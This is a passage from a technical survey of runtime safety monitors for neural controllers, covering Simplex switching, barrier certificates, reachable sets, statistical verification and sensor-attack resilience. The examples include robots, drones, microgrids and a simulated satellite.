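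They tested this on simulated F-16 aircraft, with collision-avoidance networks designed for pairs of aircraft as the backup controller. When three aircraft used the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, against a required 1,500. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, but computing time could be a problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Running it for fifteen aircraft one after another would simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions.

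In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) reduced the check to evaluating a formula. They certify the backup controller with a barrier function h, which in their version is positive on the certified region. A Taylor expansion uses the current value of h and its rates of change to predict its value one control period ahead. The module switches to the backup controller if the prediction minus a bound on its error is zero or less. It also switches if the state could leave its permitted range within one period, because the error bound holds only within that range.

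The method was applied to a microgrid, a small local power network, whose voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of a set value. When a faulty controller kept raising the voltage, the module switched controllers about three control periods (roughly 9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have left that range.

### Regions that depend on the path ahead

The 2025 delivery robot used one region for every path. A sharp left-hand bend makes recovery harder from some states and easier from others, so a region for all bends contains only the states that are recoverable on every one. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, compute a separate region for each range of path curvature and select among them while the robot drives. Their model is

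dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω − vκ cos θ / (1 − κy),

where v is the speed, ω the turning rate and κ the curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the bend. The backup controllers steer towards a point further along the path and slow down in tight bends.

The first step finds a small core region by contraction analysis, which examines whether neighbouring runs approach each other. If two runs differ by a tiny amount δ, this difference changes at the rate J(x)δ, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed loop. The distance δᵀPδ shrinks if

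δᵀ(JᵀP + PJ)δ < 0 for every δ other than zero.

This is the Lyapunov condition with J(x) in place of the fixed matrix A. It must hold at every state in the ellipse and for every curvature. A program bounds J over boxes of states and ranges of curvature, and splits any box where the bounds are too loose. It then searches for the largest c for which the proof succeeds.

The program then extends this core using reachable sets. For each range of curvature, it takes a cell of start states and computes every state the robot could reach from it in the next 3.5 s. It describes this set with a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error, which follows curved shapes more closely than a box does. The program adds the cell to the region if all reachable states stay within 1 m of the path and the whole set enters the core ellipse within the 3.5 s. Otherwise it splits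 the cell in two and tries again, up to ten times. This resembles the splitting in ε-ProVe, but the procedure proves its result, which covers an entire recovery instead of a single decision. The computation took about 100 minutes for each setting of the backup controller.

During operation, the decision module estimates which curvature ranges the robot will meet before it could complete a recovery, and accepts only states that lie in the regions for all of those ranges. A gentle bend may involve two or three ranges, and the intersection of their regions is at least as large as a region that must hold for every range.

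Jäger and colleagues assume that a robot starting in the regions for two successive bends will recover on both. Their simulations on paths with randomly changing bends support this, but the separate proofs do not establish it. Each proof shows that the robot recovers if the curvature stays within one range, but during the first bend the robot could drift to a state from which it can no longer recover on the second.

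Several backup controllers can share the work. The researchers compared 24 settings and kept two, one that drives at 1 m/s and recovers from more states, and one that drives at 1.5 m/s. Three rules govern the switching:

- The policy's action goes ahead if at least one backup controller could recover from the predicted next state. The module remembers which one, and that controller takes over when no controller passes the test any longer.
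- During a recovery, a faster backup controller may replace the active one once the predicted state lies in its region.
- The policy regains control when the state enters the active controller's core ellipse, with no fixed waiting time.

### From the equations to the pavement

The first tests simulated the same equations that the proofs use. One of the backup controllers also served as the unverified policy, and the researchers reversed its steering for three seconds in each run. The decision module used a lookahead of one control period (0.05 s). In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. With both backup controllers available, the faulty controller stayed in control until the robot was an average of 0.44 m from the path, compared with 0.39 m with only the faster backup controller.

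The next tests used Gazebo, a robot simulator, with wheel slip, sensor noise and position updates only once a second. The last used the physical robot on circular tracks, again with injected faults. One step of look-ahead was no longer enough:

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation in Gazebo (circular track) | Largest deviation of the physical robot | Interventions on the robot | Violations of the 1 m limit |
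|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

In Gazebo simulations, ten steps had appeared to be enough. On the physical robot, there were three violations at ten steps, all with the pair of backup controllers, when the module switched directly to the faster one. Each controller used alone had none in 86 interventions. The pair therefore had a larger operating region in the equations but was less safe on the robot. Even at 15 steps, where there were no violations in 70 interventions, the true rate could still be about 4 per cent.

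The proofs do not carry over because the model lets the robot change its speed and turning rate instantly and omits wheel slip. A longer look-ahead compensates by triggering the switch earlier. At 1 m/s, the robot travels 0.75 m in 15 steps, a large part of the 1 m it is allowed to stray. The researchers found this margin by experiment, so it may not hold for another surface or a heavier load. They suggest adding slip, motor delay and acceleration limits to the offline model, which would make the margin part of the proof.

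Varying a model's parameters is a weaker remedy. Nesti and colleagues changed their pendulum's parameters by 5 per cent and sampled states on the edge of the ellipsoid, and the backup controller recovered from all of them. Such a test can reveal that a region is sensitive to small errors in mass or length, but not that the model omits an effect entirely. Other monitors check the dynamics model during operation.

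In the final test, Jäger and colleagues let a neural policy drive the robot around an urban track. They had trained the policy by behavioural cloning, to imitate recordings of a person driving the robot. With a look-ahead of 12 steps, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path in three runs. Excluding activations at the start and end of the path, the backup controllers took over about once per run, for roughly a second. Three runs provide little evidence about rare failures, and without runs of the policy alone it is unclear whether the interventions were needed.

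The module used little of the robot's 50 ms control period. Over 81,749 decisions on the physical robot, it took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most. The longest observed time is almost 150 times the average and is not a guaranteed upper bound. The researchers say the worst case needs a proper timing analysis.

The method also depends on estimating the curvature correctly, which the module does by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. Fitting many points smooths out noise but underestimates sharp bends, so the module can miss states from which the robot cannot recover. With few points, noise causes false alarms. The robot used many points and still had a false alarm when its navigation software redrew the path.

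### Deceiving the policy and deceiving the monitor

Simplex can contain an attack on the neural policy because its proof holds whatever the policy does. Damare and colleagues searched near 100,000 microgrid states for ones in which the neural controller would choose an unrecoverable action. They found eight, six and five such states for three versions of the network. All of them led to a voltage violation with the neural controller alone, and none did with Simplex. The decision module read the true state throughout the test.

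Nesti and colleagues tested a monitor on a rover that drives along a corridor and measures the distance to walls and obstacles with a laser scanner. They set the monitor's safety zones by experiment, so the zones are not a certified region. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one laser reading, or 100 ms. The researchers then doubled the network's output to simulate an attack on the policy's commands. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

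This protection depends on isolation. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into separate virtual machines, kept the monitor and the laser scanner on a side without internet access. An intruder on the neural side could change the commands but not the distances that the monitor read. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex whose decision module watches the physical state and also checks the computer system for signs of an attack.

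False monitor readings are more dangerous because they can suppress the alarm, as with the braking car's faulty distance sensor. Switching to the backup controller may not help either. If the delivery robot's position estimate is wrong, a backup that uses the same estimate will steer towards the wrong line. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore argues that a safety case for Simplex has to examine everything the two sides share, including sensors, power, processors and timing.

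*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves when a monitor can withstand falsified readings. The paper is about mobile phone networks, but its argument is general. If an attacker controls up to q unknown measurement channels and there is no measurement noise, the Simplex guarantee holds if and only if the monitor could still determine the safety-relevant quantity after losing any 2q channels.

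An example with distance sensors shows why the number is 2q. If one of two sensors reads 2 m, the other reads 0.3 m, and either may be false, no program can determine whether an obstacle is close, however much computing power it has. With three sensors, the two correct readings agree, so the program can reject the false one. If trusted sensors can determine the relevant quantity by themselves, the monitor can tolerate an attacker who controls all the others. With three trusted counters, the monitor in Al-Eryani's example network could tolerate six corrupted channels instead of two.

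If too few channels are uncompromised, a conservative monitor can still switch to the backup controller whenever any state consistent with the readings is unsafe. This preserves safety but lets an attacker trigger the switch at will, so the robot may never finish its task.

The monitor can also test whether its readings are live. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026), an attacker replays old observations to a robot arm, so the distance to a person's arm appears to grow while it actually shrinks. Watermarking adds small random changes to the commands, which affect live observations but not replayed ones. Without Simplex, the robot came within 3 cm of the person's arm in 20 of 30 episodes. When the decision module stopped the robot on evidence of a replay, the robot never came that close, although two of the 30 stops came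 before the attack began.

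## Start regions verified by sampling for a cart-pole and a quadrotor

The proofs for the delivery robot used two state variables, its distance from the path and its heading. A quadrotor has twelve state variables, three for position, three for orientation, and the rate of change of each. Dividing a twelve-dimensional region into cells and proving recovery from every cell quickly becomes impractical, so engineers certify the region by sampling instead. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo train a neural policy and enlarge its start region as long as the simulated runs succeed.

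The cart-pole is a cart on a rail that has to keep a pole upright while moving to a commanded position. A run is safe if the cart stays within 0.35 m of the centre, the pole stays within 0.8 rad (46 degrees) of upright, and neither moves too fast. The quadrotor has to fly to a commanded point and hover there without exceeding its limits on position, tilt and speed.

### Growing the region round by round

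The first region is an ellipsoid of states s with sᵀPs ≤ 1. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo compute it from a linear model and a linear controller, using a Lyapunov function as in the path-following example. The ellipsoid is forward invariant for that model and controller. The neural policy then has to learn to stay safe from the same start states in a nonlinear simulation.

They train it with an evolution strategy, which tries out random changes to the network's weights. For each random change ζ, the program simulates whole runs with the weights θ + ηζ and θ − ηζ, where η is a small step. Each of the two networks gets a score h, its reward minus a penalty for broken limits. With t networks tried in a round, the weights then move in the direction

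g = (1/t) Σ (h₊ − h₋) ζ.

If adding ζ works better than subtracting it, the weights move in the direction of ζ. The method needs only the score of each run, so it works with any simulator.

A scenario is a start state together with a sequence of disturbances. Training and testing alternate as follows:

1. Train the policy on a small set of scenarios until it breaks no limit in any of them.
2. Draw new scenarios at random from the whole region and simulate them.
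3. If any of them fails, add it to the training set and return to step 1.
4. If none fails, accept the region, lengthen one axis of the ellipsoid and train again.
5. If no policy passes for the longer axis, go back to the last accepted policy and region, and leave that axis alone from then on.

The procedure ends when no axis can grow further. On up to 1,000 processor cores, it took about two hours for the cart-pole and 14 to 32 hours for the quadrotor.

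Step 2 is statistical model checking, which tests a property on random runs until there are enough to support a statistical claim. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) introduced the loop of training and checking for a fixed set of start states and used it on simulated walking robots, including a humanoid. They also applied the check to 25 pretrained policies from a public collection, and only six passed.

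### The certificate and the number of runs

The final certificate has the following form. With confidence at least 1 − δ,

Pr(the run breaks a limit or earns less than a stated reward) ≤ ε.

The probability is over start states drawn uniformly from the region and disturbances drawn from a stated random process. Each run has a finite length of H steps. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo set both ε and δ to 1 per cent. In the version trained for robustness, the process multiplies each sensor reading by 1 + w, where w is random with a standard deviation of 0.05, and adds noise of 1 per cent of the permitted range to each motor command. The cart-pole's hardware runs lasted 1,000 steps, but the paper does not give the H used for the certificate. The simulation rewards it reports are consistent with about 500 steps, or ten seconds at 50 decisions a second.

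ε limits the share of scenarios that fail, and δ is the risk that the test runs were unrepresentative. A failure rate of 1 per cent is high for a flying machine. A drone that makes 20 flights a day could crash every five days without contradicting the certificate.

As with ε-ProVe's single decisions, n independent runs all succeed with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ if the true failure rate is above ε. This is at most δ if

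n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

With ε and δ both at 1 per cent, 459 failure-free runs are enough. Lowering δ to 0.1 per cent raises the number to 688, while lowering ε to 0.1 per cent raises it to 4,603. Guaranteeing a lower failure rate therefore takes many more additional runs than increasing confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of state variables, so sampling still works for a quadrotor. The test in *SMC-ES* is stricter than this minimum and required well over 1,000 successful runs in a row.

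Repeated checks weaken the stated confidence. A bad policy has up to a 1 per cent chance of passing each check, and the loop produces new candidates until one passes. With 20 checks, the chance that the final certificate is wrong could be as high as 20 per cent. Dividing δ by the number of checks restores the confidence, which for 20 checks raises the minimum from 459 runs per check to 757. Neither paper describes such a correction.

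### How far the regions grew

The verified region grew to 6.14 times the size of the original ellipsoid for the cart-pole and 224.04 times for the quadrotor. If these are volume ratios, the difference comes almost entirely from the number of dimensions, because the average axis grew by a factor of about 1.57 for both the cart-pole, with 4 dimensions (1.57⁴ ≈ 6), and the quadrotor, with 12 (1.57¹² ≈ 224).

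The original ellipsoid comes from a proof about a linear model, whereas the enlarged one comes from sampled runs of a nonlinear simulation and allows some failures. The simulation results do not include the linear controller, so it is unclear how much of the growth comes from the neural policy and how much from the more permissive test.

In twelve dimensions, the original ellipsoid fills only 0.45 per cent of the enlarged one, which is less than ε. A policy could therefore fail from every start in the original region and still satisfy the certificate for the enlarged one. To guard against this, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo tested the original region separately and found no violations there either.

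Four policies trained by reinforcement learning failed the same checks, although their training had converged. On the enlarged regions, they broke a limit in 7 to 20 per cent of cart-pole runs and 15 to 54 per cent of quadrotor runs.

### Tests on hardware

The hardware tests compared the linear controller with two neural policies, one trained with noise and one without. The physical cart started 0.10, 0.20 or 0.28 m from its target, with and without a powerful fan blowing on it, and each run lasted 20 seconds. The paper reports no failures in any of the 18 combinations of controller, starting distance and fan setting. The policy trained with noise settled in less than two seconds every time, while the other neural policy took at least 14. The paper does not state how many times each combination was run. If each was run once, the policy trained with noise succeeded in six runs out of six,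 which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage. Without the fan, all three controllers completed the course. With the fan, both neural policies completed it and the linear controller failed. The paper again does not report the number of flights. The fan test also lies outside the certificate, which covers random noise that averages to zero, whereas a fan pushes steadily. The neural policies' success is evidence of robustness, but it does not follow from the certificate.

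Curcio, Cao and Caccamo propose the size of the verified region as a measure of whether a policy is ready for deployment. To support this, they compared policies from the first and last rounds of growth. The first-round cart-pole policy trained without noise could not stabilise the real pole. Neither first-round quadrotor policy completed the course in Gazebo, although the final ones did. But the final policies had also trained for longer and on harder starts, so the comparison does not show that region size explains the difference.

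A later experiment by the same group is evidence against using region size as a criterion. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) applies the same certificate to very small networks. In one design the network controls the quadrotor alone, and in the other it adds a correction to a linear controller. The combined design passed verification more often and had larger verified regions on average. It also performed better in the Gazebo simulator, which matched the manufacturer's model of the drone. On the real quadrotor, however, it crashed at both 50 and 100 decisions a second, while the network alone completed the course. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which depends on an approximate model and performs badly when the real drone differs from it.

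### What a monitor can do with a start region

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo use the region to assess policies before deployment and mention runtime monitoring only as related work. The monitors described here are inferred from their certificate.

The most natural use is a check before each run. The program computes sᵀPs with the enlarged region's matrix, which takes about 150 multiplications for the quadrotor, and blocks the policy from starting if the result is above 1. If the state measures position relative to the target, every new waypoint is a new start, so the monitor could hold back the next waypoint until the drone is slow and level enough to pass the check.

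Running the same test throughout a run would cause false alarms, because the enlarged region is not forward invariant. For example, if the pole is leaning right and the cart is near the right edge of the region, the cart has to drive further right to get under the pole, so it briefly leaves the region even though the run is safe.

Passing the test during a run is also weak evidence of safety, because the certificate only bounds the share of failures among starting states sampled uniformly. A running policy may bring the system into combinations of speed and angle that uniform sampling almost never produces.

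An alarm for the whole run needs additional simulations. Engineers could simulate 459 new runs and record the highest value of sᵀPs across all of them, for example 1.8. The formula for failure-free runs then gives 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of runs under the simulated conditions exceed 1.8. A real run that exceeds 1.8 is either one of these rare runs or a sign that conditions have changed. This threshold limits false alarms when the system behaves as simulated, but it does not limit missed detections or show that a backup controller could still recover when the alarm sounds.

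### What remains of the guarantee after a shift

Suppose the physics stays the same but the start states or disturbances follow a different distribution. Let B be the set of scenarios that end in failure, p the probability density used for the certificate and q the density in use. If q is nowhere more than c times p, then

Pr(failure in use) = ∫_B q ≤ c ∫_B p ≤ cε.

With ε = 1 per cent, the bound on the failure rate is 5 per cent at c = 5 and 100 per cent at c = 100, where it guarantees nothing.

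The other bound uses the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Failure is one such event, so

Pr(failure in use) ≤ ε + d.

A distance of 0.2 therefore gives a limit of 21 per cent.

Both limits quickly become useless in twelve dimensions. Suppose a cautious operator shrinks the start region to two-thirds of its size along every axis and draws starts evenly from this smaller ellipsoid. It fills only 0.8 per cent of the original volume, so c is about 130 and d is 0.99. These starts are closer to a steady hover and probably easier, but the limits must hold even if all the failing starts are among them.

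If the physics changes too, the set B changes with it, and whole trajectories have to be compared. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) treats the gap between simulator and reality this way. Its method first requires a limit on the distance between simulated and real trajectories. If that distance is measured by total variation, a guarantee is possible only if the permitted failure rate is larger than the distance.

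Small errors add up over a run. Suppose one rotor's command is always too high by 0.1 per cent of its range, which is a tenth of the certified noise's standard deviation. The total variation distance between the assumed and actual disturbance distributions is 0.04 for a single step but 0.74 over 500 steps, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 75 per cent. The drone would probably fly almost as well as before, but the bound does not guarantee it.

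Engineers don't know c or d when the system is in use. c depends on the highest ratio of the two densities anywhere, and any log of real flights could miss a narrow peak in that ratio. Data can put a lower limit on d, for instance if a classifier can tell real runs from simulated ones, but the guarantee needs an upper limit. Hashemi and colleagues leave the choice of that limit to the user. A start check removes one part of the problem, because the monitor can refuse starts outside the region, where p is zero and no finite c exists.

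### Certifying again on runs from deployment

Engineers can avoid both bounds by measuring the failure rate again under the new conditions. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) does this for a simulated car that overtakes another while a third approaches. The ordinary controller, which ignores the other cars, crashed or left the road in 46 per cent of 50 trials. A learned safety policy takes over when a network's estimate of future safety, minus a correction for its typical error, falls to zero or below.

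The correction itself causes a distribution shift. Tabbara and colleagues calculated it from runs without the correction, but applying it makes the safety policy take over earlier, in states that were rare in its training. Of five versions trained from different random initial weights, the one with the largest correction had a violation rate of 22 per cent, compared with 2 to 8 per cent for the others. Following whichever of the five gave the highest corrected estimate at each step resulted in a rate of 4 per cent.

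The finished system then gets a certificate of its own. Tabbara and colleagues start N new runs from the distribution expected in deployment and count the k runs that fail. They describe the share of safe runs by the distribution

Beta(N − k, k + 1),

which becomes narrower as N grows. The true share is a fixed number, and the distribution expresses how confident one can be about it. For two failures in 50 runs, its mean is 94 per cent, but at 95 per cent confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 12 per cent. Fifty trials are therefore too few to rank the best versions.

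With no failures, the Beta distribution gives the same (1 − ε)ⁿ as before. With k failures, the condition becomes

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. For ε and δ of 1 per cent, 459 runs are enough without failures, 662 with one and 838 with two. The permitted number of failures has to be fixed in advance, since continuing until the count looks good would again overstate the confidence.

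The new certificate accounts for the shift caused by the switching rule. It does not cover differences between the simulator and the real system, because the "deployment" runs were also simulated. Obtaining the certificate on hardware would require hundreds of runs, some of which might end in a crash.

### Accepting a few failures for a larger region

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) proved the Beta result that Tabbara and colleagues use. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which a system will reach danger within a given time, whatever its controller does. For systems with many state variables, a neural network can learn an approximate tube by estimating how close the system will come to danger from each state under the best control. States whose estimated distance from danger is above a threshold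 form the candidate safe region. Lin and Bansal test this region by simulating the learned controller from random states in it.

Lin and Bansal's main example is a nine-variable system of three cars that must avoid each other. They used 3,684,118 simulated runs, the number that gives ε = 0.001 per cent and δ = 10⁻¹⁶ if none fails. A few badly estimated states forced the failure-free region to be small. Accepting some failures raised the limit on the failure rate from 0.001 to 0.026 per cent and enlarged the certified region by 45 per cent. In a harder task, a rocket landing among forbidden zones, no region met a limit of 0.01 per cent until they retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the same kind of test to correct the threshold of another learned safe region.

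These stricter numbers would also help with the weaknesses of the quadrotor certificate. With δ = 10⁻¹⁶, thousands of repeated checks would make no practical difference to the confidence, and reaching that δ at ε = 1 per cent takes only 3,666 runs. A tiny ε leaves room for the start states to shift. At ε = 0.001 per cent, the cautious operator with c = 130 would still have a limit of 0.13 per cent. Reducing ε barely improves the total variation bound, because d dominates the sum.

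A learned tube is also closer to what a Simplex monitor needs, since the tested controller is itself a safety controller that could take over at the threshold. But it would always take over near the edge of the region, at the points the neural policy tends to reach. The test draws its starts from the whole region, so c is again unknown.

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses two boundaries instead of one. A strict barrier function encloses a small region with a lower limit on violations, and a lenient one encloses a larger region with a higher limit. The sampled runs leave the most doubt about the states between the two boundaries, so further training concentrates on starts that lead there. For a simulated cart-pole, this narrowed the estimated range for the violation probability from 21–48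 per cent to 10–15 per cent, while continuing with ordinary training left it at 21–43 per cent.

A monitor could use the space between the boundaries as a warning zone, where the robot slows down before a full alarm, although Prashant and Easwaran do not propose this. Even inside the strict boundary, the violation probability is around 10 per cent, which is too high for the policy to act unsupervised. Their guarantee also assumes that the runs collected in training represent those in deployment.

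## A learned barrier checked ahead of a satellite's trajectory

The quadrotor's certificate comes from sampling, so a small share of runs may still fail. With a barrier function, engineers can prove that no run starting in a given region will fail. They often train a neural network to serve as the barrier function, but training does not guarantee that the network meets the conditions for a barrier, and proving that it does so everywhere can take hours. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) instead checks the conditions during operation, and only around states the system could soon reach.

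### The three conditions

Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input, such as a satellite's thrust. The term f(x) describes the motion with the engines off, and g(x)u is the effect of the input. A function B is a barrier function if

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every start state,
2. B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state, and
3. ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0.

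The signs are the reverse of those for the barrier in the first section. The gradient ∇B lists how strongly B depends on each state variable, so the first term of condition 3 is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. The function α is increasing and satisfies α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is α(B) = B.

Condition 3 lets B fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. With α(B) = B, it gives

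B(x(t)) ≥ B(x(0))e^(−t),

which never becomes negative. To reach an unsafe state, a run would have to cross the boundary where B = 0, and there B cannot fall at all. The region where B ≥ 0 is therefore forward invariant.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this argument to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s. The theorem applies a condition only at the boundary and requires a nonzero gradient there. To see why the gradient matters, take a point that moves left at 1 m/s and the function B = x³. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so B is momentarily constant and appears to meet the condition, but the point continues to negative x, where B is negative.

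If u in condition 3 is the policy's own action, the barrier proves that the policy is safe. A control barrier function requires only that some permitted action satisfies the condition, so it must be paired with a filter that corrects the policy's action, like the one on the indoor robot.

### Why a full proof is expensive

One way to prove the conditions is to evaluate them on a grid. If the barrier and the system change by at most L per unit of distance, a grid with spacing c/L determines the conditions to a precision of c. With d state variables, each between 0 and 1, the grid has about (L/c)^d points. A satellite has six state variables, so for L/c = 100 the grid has about a trillion points. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a grid along a single trajectory needs only about L/c points, which is 100 here.

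That comparison understates how many points the monitor has to check, because the trajectory is not known in advance and the monitor has to cover every path the system might take in the next few seconds. If these paths fill a box a tenth as wide as the state space in each direction, the grid has a million points, which is still only a millionth of the full grid.

Exact verifiers avoid grids by using the structure of the network. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input. Otherwise it outputs zero. As long as the same neurons are active, the network is a linear function of the state, so it divides the state space into flat-sided pieces, each with a constant gradient. For forward invariance, a verifier needs to check only the pieces that the boundary B = 0 passes through. If the system's equations are also linear, each check is a small set of linear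 inequalities. Extra conditions apply where pieces meet, because the gradient jumps there.

The number of pieces grows quickly with network size. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which presents a verifier of the same name, reports the number of boundary pieces in barriers for one spacecraft approaching another. A barrier with two layers of 8 neurons had 2,868 pieces, and one with four layers of 8 had 6,371. One with two layers of 16 had about 204,000, even after training with a light penalty for complicated boundaries. A stronger penalty cut the four-layer network's count to 627 without shrinking the region the barrier covered.

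*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the conditions where pieces meet. Its method can also prove that a barrier is invalid, whereas a failed check in the older method used for comparison does not settle whether the barrier is valid. Even so, for one system with six variables, the time rose from about six minutes for two layers of 8 neurons to more than eight hours for two layers of 12.

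### Checking only the pieces within reach

The monitor needs the barrier network, a model of the satellite and the limits on its thrust. It does not need the policy. At each observation it does the following:

1. Starting from the current state, it computes a set that contains every state the satellite could reach in the next control interval under any permitted thrust, then extends this set one interval at a time. The growing set is called a cone.
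2. If the cone contains no unsafe state up to the chosen horizon, the monitor raises no alarm.
3. If the cone contains an unsafe state, the monitor searches the line between that state and the current one, halving the interval until it finds a linear piece on the boundary B = 0.
4. It checks the barrier conditions on this piece and then on the neighbouring pieces, whose patterns of active neurons differ by a single neuron. It ignores pieces outside the cone.
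5. If any piece fails, the monitor raises an alarm and triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

The barrier therefore matters only when the satellite could reach an unsafe state within the horizon. Otherwise, the cone alone shows that the satellite is safe for that period, even if the barrier is wrong. Once the algorithm reports a violation, it keeps reporting one at every later step.

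The guarantee from a passed check depends on which thrust step 4 uses. The formal condition contains the policy's own action, which the monitor cannot know in advance, and Henzinger and colleagues do not explain which action the check uses instead. If the condition must hold for every permitted thrust, a pass is valid for any policy, but few barriers would pass. If one suitable thrust is enough, as in SEEV, a pass shows only that a safe action exists on that piece, and the policy may choose a different one.

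### How far ahead to look

Let ε be the time between observations and h the warning time the fail-safe needs. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the alarm comes early enough if every check looks 2ε + h ahead and finishes in less than ε.

Suppose a check starts at time 0 and finishes before the next one starts at ε. The second check may not finish until just before 2ε, so the monitor may have to rely on the first result until then. That result must still cover another h at 2ε, so it has to extend to 2ε + h.

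For the braking car, h would be the 3.3 s it needs to stop from 20 m/s on a dry road. With an observation every 0.1 s, the monitor would have to look about 3.5 s ahead. The proof also assumes that, before the system starts, someone has checked its first ε + h seconds.

If a check takes longer than ε, several checks can run in parallel. If each check takes up to m observation intervals, the look-ahead is (m + 1)ε + h, by the same argument.

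### The satellite study

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another while staying within its line of sight. The state has three coordinates of relative position and three of relative velocity. The policy sets the thrust along each axis every 0.1 s.

They first tried to verify four barriers offline with SEEV. It verified the barrier with two layers of 8 neurons in 50 seconds and the one with four layers of 8 in 253 seconds. It found a violation in the barrier with 16 layers of 16 neurons after six seconds, since a single counterexample is enough to disprove a barrier. It reached no result within two hours for the barrier with eight layers of 16.

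The monitor then ran on 323 trajectories from random start states. It raised no alarm for the two proven barriers, even when it looked 200 steps ahead. For the 16-layer barrier, the number of alarms depended strongly on the look-ahead:

| Look-ahead | Trajectories with an alarm | Share of 323 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps (4 s) | 5 | 2% |
| 80 steps (8 s) | 31 | 10% |
| 120 steps (12 s) | 68 | 21% |
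| 160 steps (16 s) | 124 | 38% |
| 200 steps (20 s) | 181 | 56% |

The monitor also found violations in the eight-layer barrier, including five trajectories at 40 steps, which settled a question the offline verifier had left open after two hours. The published counts for this barrier at longer look-aheads do not add up to 323, so they are unreliable for comparison.

Most of the increase in alarms probably comes from the growth of the cone, because a larger cone is far more likely to contain a faulty piece of the boundary. Ignoring gravity, a look-ahead five times as long makes the range of possible velocities along each axis five times as wide and the range of positions 25 times as wide. The volume of a box around the reachable states therefore grows by a factor of 125³, or about two million.

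An alarm means that the satellite could reach a boundary piece where the barrier fails under some permitted thrust. The alarms are correct about the barrier, but some may be false as warnings that the satellite will become unsafe, because the policy may never steer there. The study does not report how many of the 181 trajectories became unsafe. At 40 steps, 318 trajectories had no alarm even though the barrier was wrong. Henzinger and colleagues conclude that an incorrect certificate may be good enough in part of the state space.

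How long a fail-safe takes to act is therefore a better basis for choosing the look-ahead than the number of violations found. If a backup controller can make the satellite safe within 4 s, looking 20 s ahead mainly adds permanent interruptions. The longer look-ahead is more useful during testing, where the aim is to find faults.

The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average, within the 100 ms control interval. The timing proof depends on the slowest single check, which the study does not report. Checks are slowest near the boundary, where the cone contains many pieces.

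### Reachable sets without a barrier

A monitor can also recompute reachable sets during operation instead of using a barrier. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Case Study* for a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. Its neural policy had learned a left turn from 100 demonstrations without obstacles. The researchers then placed random obstacles in its way, which an offline certificate could not have included.

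Every 0.2 s, the program POLAR-Express computes a set containing all positions the Turtlebot could reach under its neural policy. If this set overlaps an obstacle, a backup controller steers around it, and the policy regains control once its reachable set is clear. Because POLAR-Express analyses the policy's network, it can leave out actions the policy would not take, whereas the satellite's cone must allow for every permitted thrust. But the Turtlebot switches controllers whenever the set touches an obstacle, while the satellite monitor first checks whether the barrier rules out reaching one.

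A longer look-ahead made the robot more cautious here too. When Yang and colleagues raised it from 10 to 30 steps, the backup controller's share of the driving time rose from 27 to 32 per cent. These shares and the reported backup times imply that the whole task took about 89 s instead of 78 s. Each check also took longer, so the checks ran less often. Approximation errors accumulated in the reachable set, which could trigger unnecessary switches.

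Yang and colleagues assume that the backup controller is safe and can bring the robot to a point where the policy can resume, but they note that the controller could lead the robot into states from which the policy cannot recover. They tested the method only in simulation and left uncertainty in the model to future work.

### Wrong models and late backups

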